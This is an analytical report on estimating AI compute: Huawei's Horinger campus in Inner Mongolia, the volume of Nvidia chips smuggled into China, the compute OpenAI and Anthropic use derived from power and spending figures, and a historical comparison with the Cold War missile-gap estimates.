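Building 2 should follow in December. A local government notice says the building passed a completion filing around September 23, and Epoch AI allows three more months to install the servers.

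Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to estimate the combined capacity of Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 at 286 MW. Because Huawei may not have filled the buildings, Epoch AI multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the wider district around the campus. Applying that share to 286 MW gives 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects from the four buildings once Building 2 opens.

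Xataka reports that Epoch AI used Huawei's sales to infer the chip types and estimated that the campus holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. If that is right, this one campus holds about a sixth of the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count.

The 76% is the weakest number in the estimate. It covers a whole district of data centers, not just Huawei's buildings, and is based on racks rather than power, although one rack of AI chips can draw many times the power of an ordinary one. The campus would have 224 MW of IT power and about 107,000 H100e if Huawei had filled all three working buildings, and about 53,000 H100e if it had filled half the space.

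Epoch AI checked its power estimate against a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. At a PUE of 1.2, the substation could supply about 253 MW to computers. That is enough for four buildings at 76% but not at 100%, so discounting to 76% looks reasonable if the campus has no other supply.

Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, as much as Epoch AI's entire count for Chinese owners at the end of 2025. Horinger's share would still be only about 9% if all its racks were full, and a little under 5% if half were. The discount for unfilled racks understates Horinger's relative size if Epoch AI did not apply a similar one to Colossus 2, and its standard formulas include none.

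Less efficient chips explain only part of the gap. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, while Abilene has about 1,240, or 2.6 times as many. If Colossus 2 is as efficient as Abilene, the rest of its fourteenfold lead over Horinger comes from having five to six times the IT power. Horinger's ratio depends on the assumed chip types but not on how full the racks are, because empty racks reduce the power and the chip count in the same proportion.

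Epoch AI's database also includes a larger Chinese site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with an estimated 123,000 H100e, or about 11% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

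## Estimating smuggled chips

Company accounts and satellite images are little help in counting smuggled chips, because the accounts show a sale to somebody else and the images can't show how a chip reached a building. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore makes two estimates of the number, using evidence from different steps in the smuggling process. The first step is diversion, in which a chip leaves the legal supply chain outside China. The second is resale, in which the chip reaches a user inside China, usually through a dealer. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

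### What is alleged and what is proven

The diversion estimate starts from 12 cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student and six A100s. The two largest, Supermicro with 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed with 111,000, make up about 90% of the total.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro: co-founder Wally Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Steven Chang and contractor Willy Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025, and had them repacked in unmarked boxes for China. The department says at least $510 million of servers arrived there in a few weeks of April and May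 2025, but gives no total for the whole period. It also alleges that the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers for auditors to inspect, and that Sun used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto them.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027, while Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Ron Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. After Sun's plea, the existence of a scheme is hard to doubt, but no trial has yet tested the quantities.

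The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is much weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI counts the difference of about 50,000 as its Megaspeed case. But those chips may be in a warehouse or on a ship, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion.

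American officials have since confirmed an investigation that began in 2024. The Justice Department now leads the criminal side, but authorities have disclosed no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In late November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Supplying them with any goods covered by US export rules now requires a license, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that in the rule, the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired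 an American law firm to inventory its chips. If Megaspeed publishes the result, outsiders can check the figure of 50,000.

When a plea agreement does give a quantity, the number of chips that arrived can be far below the number ordered. In the Hao Global case, the buyer first agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo, according to The Wire China. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that the plea deal indicates reached China.

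### From 282,000 to 530,000

Journalists and prosecutors don't find all the smuggling, so the next step is to divide by a detection rate, the share of diverted compute that has come to light. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%. Dividing 282,000 by 25% gives 1.1 million H100e, but the published median for the diversion route is about 530,000. Most of the difference comes from discounts that Epoch AI applies before dividing, which are described in the report's notes.

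Some discounts are specific to a case. For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. The lower figure is half the purchases, since the indictment alleges that "most" of the servers were diverted. For Megaspeed it assumes anything from zero to 50,000 chips. A general discount for inaccurate reporting then multiplies everything by about 80%, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. Taking the middle of each range gives:

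Supermicro: 75% of 141,000 ≈ 106,000 H100e

Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 ≈ 55,000 H100e

Ten smaller cases ≈ 30,000 H100e

Total after reporting discount: 191,000 × 0.80 ≈ 153,000 H100e

Estimated diversion: 153,000 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 620,000 H100e

That is still about 90,000 above the published median. The notes give ranges but not the most likely values within them, and the smaller cases have their own discounts. If the middle value for Megaspeed were 12,000 chips instead of 25,000, the gap would close.

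Epoch AI also gives two versions of the detection range. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a note has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The model probably uses the note's range, because 24.5% is the midpoint between 10% and 60% on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that may be off by a multiple. The midpoint between 10% and 80% would be 28%. The discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate. With the other inputs at their middle values, 80% detection implies about 190,000 H100e and 60% implies about 255,000. Both ranges start at 10%, which implies 1.5 million.

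A fixed detection rate also makes the estimate depend heavily on single cases. The Supermicro case accounts for more than half of the 191,000 above. Without that indictment, the same formula would have given about 280,000 H100e instead of 620,000, even though the same number of chips would have reached China. An analyst could correct for this by assuming a lower rate while a large case is still secret, but wouldn't know when there is one.

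### Counting the sellers

The resale route begins with dealers in China, who are easier to find than smugglers because selling these chips is legal there and dealers want customers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to have the chips and spoke to 11. The calculation is:

Chips smuggled = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share sold through vendors

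For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there are 38 to 150 vendors and is 95% confident that each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each, which gives a total of 117,000 chips. But a few very large sellers pull the average well above the midpoint. If sales per vendor follow a lognormal distribution, in which half and double the middle value are equally likely, the average is about 2,700 chips and the total about 200,000. Epoch AI's model gives a total between these two, because it lets sales differ between vendors but also assumes they have good and bad years together. It assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, so its last step raises the total by about a fifth to include the rest.

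The number of vendors was less widely reported for 2025, so the model uses a wider range of 20 to 200. It also allows for larger sellers between April and July, when the US government had restricted the H20 and demand for smuggled chips rose. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth in that period.

This route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e over the two years, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Nearly all of the estimate is based on what dealers told reporters, and dealers have reason to exaggerate their stock. Chips sold between dealers could also be counted twice, and the report describes no deduction for that.

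### Why the blend is narrower than its parts

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by taking a random draw from each, averaging the draws with more weight on diversion, and repeating this many times. The median of these averages is 660,000, which is closer to the resale median of 700,000 than to the diversion median of 530,000, despite the weighting. This is because both distributions have long upper tails, which raise their means above their medians (to roughly 660,000 for diversion and 890,000 for resale, if both are lognormal), and averaging pulls the result toward the means.

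The interval narrows because an extreme draw for one route is usually combined with a more ordinary draw for the other. If the routes are independent, both draws fall in their top 5% only one time in 400. With lognormal distributions and a 60% weight on diversion, this procedure gives a median of about 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost exactly the published figures.

Averaging the two routes makes sense if both are noisy measurements whose errors cancel. But the routes are not fully independent. Five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence, and the $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times reported for mid-2025 may include servers from the Supermicro scheme. One of the models may also be wrong. An analyst who thought so could take each draw from one route or the other instead of averaging, which would give a median of about 590,000 and an interval of 190,000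 to 1.9 million under the same assumptions.

The choice affects how confident anyone should be in the minimum. Epoch AI says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. The blend supports that, but the diversion route alone leaves about a one in five chance that the total is below 300,000.

### Three estimates with common ancestors

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave the first of the three main public estimates, a median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone. Its model has two pathways. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server builders and send some of the chips to China. Nine months later, prosecutors described a scheme similar to the second pathway, which is some evidence for the model. CNAS also found 132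 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk treated every chip in the CNAS figure for 2024 as an H100. Epoch AI reads the CNAS model as including about one-third A100s, which are slower, so the 140,000 chips should count as closer to 103,000 H100e. For 2025, the two later estimates differ less in chips (216,000 and 280,000) than in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were from the faster Blackwell generation.

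The three estimates are far from independent. Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of vendors in 2024 and for sales per vendor from CNAS, and it thanks contributors to both earlier estimates for their feedback. All three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. The diversion route is the most independent part, but its largest case was also used in ChinaTalk's model. Even agreement between independent estimates would be weak evidence here, because the CNAS interval for 2024 runs from about 17,500 to 780,000 chips, a factor of 45.

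The Supermicro indictment shows how sensitive such models are to a single new case. Before the indictment, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. Zakaria then raised the lower bound on smuggling, which raised the median by 30%, to 312,000. Some increase was reasonable, because the case was larger than any known before. But the earlier estimate was already meant to include undiscovered smuggling, such as the Supermicro servers, so only the part of the case that the model had not allowed for should have raised the total.

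### Could public evidence settle the detection rate?

Epoch AI bases its estimated 25% detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that server smuggling resembles fraud more than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments through the records. This is a reason to expect a higher detection rate than for drugs, but it doesn't establish whether the rate is 15% or 50%.

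Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on prosecutions. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The pattern makes sense if smugglers hide the shipments from Malaysian customs but have no need to hide them from Chinese customs. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100e. Some of it may reflect goods passing through third countries or servers without restricted chips. More importantly, nobody has established how much of the gap belongs to cases already on the list. Depending on the overlap, it could add nothing to the total or represent a flow larger than Supermicro's that the known cases miss.

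Other records show much smaller amounts. Chinese tax invoices show that one company, Sharetronic, sold about 300 servers with banned chips to a subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found 56 restricted chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the Supermicro purchases. C4ADS reasonably concludes that the true volume is almost certainly higher, but its searches found too little to show by how much.

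Serial numbers could give a better estimate of the share of smuggled chips that is detected. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch are marked. Similarly, if investigators found 1,000 smuggled chips in China and traced 250 of them to known cases, the detection rate would be about 25%. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte used serial numbers to link servers in Shanghai to shipments it had made in late 2025. But the method needs a sample chosen without regard to the known cases. Bloomberg found a 72-chip Gigabyte system at a data center linked to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed, so that find does not meet this condition. Manufacturers also rarely publish the records needed for matching.

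New prosecutions will narrow the range of possible detection rates only by lowering its upper limit. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* reports that American authorities had charged 17 people across six smuggling investigations by November 2026. If later cases prove that at least 600,000 H100e reached China by the end of 2025, the detection rate as of April 2026 could not have been above 47%, even if every chip on that month's list was genuine. That would rule out the most optimistic values. No number of new cases can rule out a rate of 10%, because there may always be more smuggling that nobody has found.

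## Estimating deployment: the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so the amount each has available can't be measured by counting the chips it owns. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading AI labs use, whoever owns the hardware. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI first with 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic third with 1.19 million.

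### Owning, renting and running

These quantities can differ widely, as they do at Google. Epoch AI estimates that the company owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that about 3.4 million of these were operating. Google rents some of the operating chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and uses others for search and advertising. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, had about 46% of the operating capacity, or 1.58 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million.

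The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic measure the chips they rent. Epoch AI counts a chip as used if the lab has it available, even when it sits idle. It does not estimate how busy the chips are, so the estimates don't measure how much computation the labs' models perform on them.

Analysts may soon find it harder to assign ownership of compute. Under a planned program called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide and manage data centers and Anthropic will lease the compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic has also signed five-year leases for TPU equipment from Broadcom, with about $161.2 billion in rent (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). An analyst could reasonably list those chips under either Anthropic or Broadcom.

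### OpenAI: gigawatts checked against dollars

Of the five labs, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years in units of power. It gave 0.2 GW for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to IT power alone, with a 10% chance that they include cooling and other overhead. It adjusts for rounding and possible error in OpenAI's number, which gives a middle value of 1.95 GW for 2025.

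The conversion to chips works as it did for Abilene, except that the analyst needs the average chip of a whole fleet. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year matched what Nvidia had been selling about one quarter earlier. A megawatt supplies about 690 H100e of Hopper chips but about 1,210 H100e of GB200s. With roughly three Hoppers for every two Blackwells, and some older A100s, the fleet averages about 890:

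1,950 MW × 893 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e

The alternative starts from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending rose throughout 2025, so the annual rate in December was higher than the year's total. If spending grew steadily across the two years, that rate would be about $24 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates the year-end rate, divides it by rental prices at the time, and gets 1.64 million H100e. A rate of $24 billion would imply a rental price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

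| Lab and date | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | None | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | None |

The largest doubt about the power method is whether the 1.9 GW included cooling. The agreement between the power and spending estimates for 2025 is some evidence that it didn't. If it had, OpenAI's fleet would have been just over 1 million H100e, slightly below the bottom of the interval from spending. Both inputs probably come from inside OpenAI, but to mislead outsiders the company would have had to inflate its power and its bills by about the same factor. There is some outside support from Nvidia,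 which wrote in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", OpenAI's usual description of itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers, though it gave no percentage.

The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the spending figure is about a third higher. Epoch AI prefers the power method in both years because it doesn't require guesses about prices or about how spending grew within the year.

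### Anthropic: dollars for 2024, a rival's memo for 2025

Anthropic has not published its power capacity, so for the end of 2024 Epoch AI relied on spending alone. The news site The Information had reported cloud bills of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. Steady growth would give a rate of about $4 billion a year at the turn of the year. Epoch AI's model assumes that more of the growth came late in 2025, which lowers the starting rate to $3.58 billion:

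$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 per hour × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The price is partly a guess. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. The assumed spending rate of $3.6 billion a year at the start of 2025 is plausible given the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, published on October 26, 2026. It shows that the company spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, or $4.7 billion at a yearly rate.

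The main input for estimating Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is a figure of 1.4 GW, which OpenAI gave its investors in a memo in April 2026. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, a newsletter piece by taekim, quotes the memo's subject line as "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI compared the 1.4 GW with its own 1.9 GW and told investors that its lead was widening. Quartz (2026) noted that both companies were then heading for stock market listings. OpenAI therefore had a reason to make Anthropic look small, so the figure is probably biased downward.

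Epoch AI gives the power figure an interval of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver fewer H100e per megawatt than the rest of the fleet. The fleet averages 865 H100e per megawatt, so the middle value of 1,377 MW corresponds to 1.19 million H100e. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

Satellite evidence provides a minimum for Anthropic's compute. Project Rainier, Amazon's program of data centers for Anthropic, is centered on the New Carlisle campus in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. A campus in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e probably also serves Anthropic, though perhaps not exclusively. Together the two campuses give 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic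 rents. That total would make a company-wide figure like 0.6 GW very hard to believe, but it isn't enough to distinguish 1.2 GW from 1.6 GW.

This check also depends on the date, because Epoch AI's count for New Carlisle rose to a million chips only days later. An opening date that is wrong by a week or two would change the year-end figure by about 200,000 H100e. By October 2026 the campus had 910 MW live, according to Heffernan's *SpaceX*, which took the number from Epoch AI's site database.

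Anthropic's reported spending for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but according to the memo, it had 74% of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI suggests that the two percentages may differ because Anthropic's growth came late in the year, because its chips are cheaper or less power-efficient, or because the figures use different accounting.

Figures from the autumn of 2026 support the first of these explanations. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), a commentary on leaked drafts of the prospectus, puts compute and infrastructure spending for all of 2025 at $7.3 billion. Since $2.33 billion of that was spent in the first half, about $5 billion was spent in the second, more than twice as much. Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion more in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending rate at the end of 2025 was therefore around $12 billion a year.

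$12 billion pays for 860,000 to 1.05 million H100e at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, the range in SemiAnalysis's surveys of Nvidia rentals that August. The price could be as low as $1.15 for a fleet with so many Amazon and Google chips, in which case the same money pays for 1.19 million. The bills therefore don't suggest that OpenAI understated Anthropic's capacity, and 1.4 GW may even be slightly high.

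The switch of methods also affects Anthropic's apparent growth. The published figures rise 5.7-fold in 2025, but one is estimated from spending and the other from power. Estimating both from spending and Nvidia rental prices gives a four- to fivefold increase.

### What the 2026 filings add

Anthropic's prospectus gives neither its compute in gigawatts nor the percentage split between chip types, so the spending method is still the main way to update the estimate. The company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, that would pay for an average of 1.7 million H100e.

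Prices have become less predictable, though. Anthropic told investors that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Google's deal with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, suggests how much more. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, which is about $4.50 per H100e-hour if they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes. If Anthropic spent a fifth of its second-quarter budget at that price and the rest at $1.50, the estimate of its compute falls from 1.7 million H100e to 1.5 million.

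Adding up known sites gives a similar number. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026, and in May Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000. Adding these to the 1.19 million from December gives 1.67 million, not including part of Colossus 2 and anything else Anthropic added.

Future commitments are much less useful for estimating the compute in use. Nolan reports that the commitments in the amended prospectus of November 2 total about $895.4 billion, but some of the contracts run until 2036, and much of the hardware they cover is not yet in place.

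OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple if newer chips give more compute per dollar. Price rises like those Anthropic reports would reduce that growth.

### Models on other companies' clouds

A business can use Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which run the model in their own data centers and resell it. Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. The chips do the same work either way, but the companies account for it differently.

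Anthropic pays for the compute behind these resold services and books all the revenue, so the chips are already in its total. OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's compute, and before 2026 it booked only a 20% share of the revenue. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received no share. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so the published estimates of 1.74 and 1.19 million H100e differ slightly in what they cover.

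Serving models sold through cloud partners probably took about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. This estimate starts from a report that the partners received $360 million, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue, as their share of sales. Epoch AI infers from the likely contract terms that these sales came to about $1 billion. Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models may have used up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet.

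On the published figures, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI. Excluding resold services for both companies lowers that to about 61%. Including them for both, using the top of the range for Microsoft, gives about 55%. OpenAI has more compute in all three cases, but the choice of whether to count resold services changes the gap by more than many analysts' revisions do.

One reason to leave Microsoft's chips out of OpenAI's total is that OpenAI can't move them from serving customers to research if Microsoft decides what runs on them. Analysts should therefore exclude these chips when estimating how large a training run OpenAI could attempt, but include them when estimating how widely people use its models.

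### Separating research from inference

Outsiders use a lab's spending to estimate how it divides its compute. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, roughly half of its total compute spending, so Epoch AI attributes half of OpenAI's chips, or about 900,000 H100e, to that work. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used a report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models and had a gross margin of 40%. At that margin, serving customers cost 60% of its $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion, which is about 40% of its combined spending on training and serving.

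Anthropic's prospectus can be used to check the outside estimate that 40% of the company's compute spending in 2025 went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that the share was at most 44% in the first half of that year, which is close to the estimate. A year later the share had fallen to at most 27%, or $2.4 billion out of $8.95 billion. Free access to Claude accounted for up to another $640 million. The remaining $5.9 billion or more went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

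The trend is the opposite of OpenAI's, whose research share fell from 2024 to 2025, so it would have been wrong to assume that both labs were moving from research to inference as they gained customers. Part of the explanation, according to Anthropic's prospectus, is that customers wanted more compute than the company could supply.

These are shares of dollars, and they correspond to shares of chips only if both kinds of work use equally expensive hardware. Anthropic also describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the allocation. The split can also change quickly, which an annual average doesn't show. In March 2025, when a new image generator brought ChatGPT a million users in an hour, OpenAI borrowed capacity from its research division, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*.

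### What users, revenue and routers add

User numbers are easier to find than any other evidence, but they are also the hardest to convert into an amount of compute. OpenAI had around one billion users as of September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Dividing them among the 870,000 H100e that served users at the end of 2025 gives one H100e for about 1,150 people. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand assumed one H100e for 300,000 casual users. A minority of heavy users, such as programmers whose agents run for hours, could account for much of that difference, but a user count doesn't show how many of them there are. OpenAI said in April that three million people a week were using Codex, its coding agent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic.

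Revenue gives more weight to heavy users, but it can badly misstate growth. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, while its cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. Using revenue to estimate inference compute would have overstated growth about sixfold, unless Anthropic's cost per unit of compute fell very sharply.

Revenue is also a poor guide to which lab has more compute. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total to about $33 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI projected roughly $36 billion for all of 2026. Sales through cloud partners make these totals hard to compare. OpenAI told its investors that under OpenAI's accounting rules, Anthropic's annual revenue rate in early 2026 would have been $22 billion instead of $30 billion.

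Routers come closer to measuring use directly. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many companies and counts the tokens. Its total rose 15-fold in the year to April 2026, according to taekim. But a router's traffic also grows when the router becomes more popular, and it doesn't include people who use ChatGPT or businesses that buy directly from Anthropic. The world's capacity to run agents grew only 4.6 times over roughly the same period, according to Epoch AI's new index. Better software and smaller models could account for part of the gap, and OpenRouter probably also gained customers faster than the market did.

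Vercel, whose platform also gives developers access to models, provides a second sample. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that Vercel's July token volume rose 59% while spending rose only 37%, because the average price per token fell by 13.6%, so spending understated the growth in tokens. Both series can show the direction of a trend, but neither gives a total for OpenAI or Anthropic.

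### From chips to tokens per day

In principle an analyst can also estimate a lab's daily tokens from its inference capacity. The calculation below is for OpenAI at the end of 2025. It borrows two assumptions from ChinaTalk's count of Chinese demand, that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour and that inference chips are busy 55% of the time:

Inference capacity = 1.74 million × 0.5 ≈ 870,000 H100e

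Tokens per day = 870,000 × 0.8 million × 24 × 0.55 ≈ 9 trillion

That is about 9,000 tokens, or perhaps 7,000 words of English, for each of a billion users. Most people read less than that from a chatbot in a day, but the total also includes reasoning that users never see and the output of coding agents.

The estimate is very uncertain. Suppose the number of chips is right within a factor of 1.35, the research split within 1.25 and the busy share within 1.5. The figure of 0.8 million tokens an hour, already doubtful for China, could easily be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction. If these four errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 5.5, so the true number could be anywhere from 1.7 to 50 trillion tokens a day.

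Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the token rate. If OpenAI published its exact chip count, its research split and its idle hours, the uncertainty would fall only from a factor of 5.5 to a factor of 5. Better chip counts will therefore not produce a good token estimate. For that, outsiders would need to know which models OpenAI runs, how large they are and how many input tokens they process for each output token.

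### Use that leaves no public trace

A model that only the company's own staff use brings in no revenue and sends no traffic through OpenRouter. Anthropic's accounts include spending on such use, but combine it with training and research in a single figure, $5.9 billion for the first half of 2026, so they don't show how much went to internal use.

OpenAI has disclosed one measure of its internal use. Its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers would pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Growth that fast can't continue for long, and a growth rate without a starting amount doesn't show how many chips the agents occupy. If the agents took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025, they would have had 87,000 H100e, enough for about 900 billion tokens a day by the calculation above. None of that use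 would have shown up in the public figures on users, revenue or router traffic.

Outsiders also cannot tell what a given chip is doing at a given hour. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips in several companies' data centers, and no public record shows how the software divides that work from hour to hour. The cloud companies that rent out the chips are better placed to know. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its compute needs while competing with it.

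## Counting missiles and space launches

Governments were estimating the size of their rivals' hidden arsenals long before anyone counted AI chips. Many of those estimates are now declassified, so readers can compare them with what the rivals had. The best-known failure is the American "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. Intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) within a few years, but in mid-1961 it had four launchers.

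### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM flight in August 1957 and put the satellite Sputnik into orbit that October. In December the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) predicted a first capability, defined as 10 missiles held by trained units, between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after that first capability and 500 two or at most three years after it. The intelligence agencies had evidence of four launches from a new test range, two of which had carried satellites. For the other two, they had little evidence beyond Soviet statements and the length of the range.

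According to the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, American intelligence could count Soviet test flights fairly well by 1959. A panel of outside experts had expected a total of 30 to 40 flights by that July, but only 25 had taken place by August. The panel concluded, correctly, that the Soviet Union was not running a crash program.

But test flights didn't show how many missiles the factories were making. The February 1960 estimate based its low forecast on the output of one plant and its high forecast on the output of two. Soviet boasts also influenced the analysts. Premier Nikita Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that mass production of ICBMs had been organized, and in June a CIA paper accepted that production had begun.

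| Date | Actual launchers | Launchers forecast in February 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, and there were already signs of the error. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the test range. CIA analyst Roland Inlow estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, which would be hard to hide. But U-2 spy planes had not photographed large areas of the country, so the launchers might have been there.

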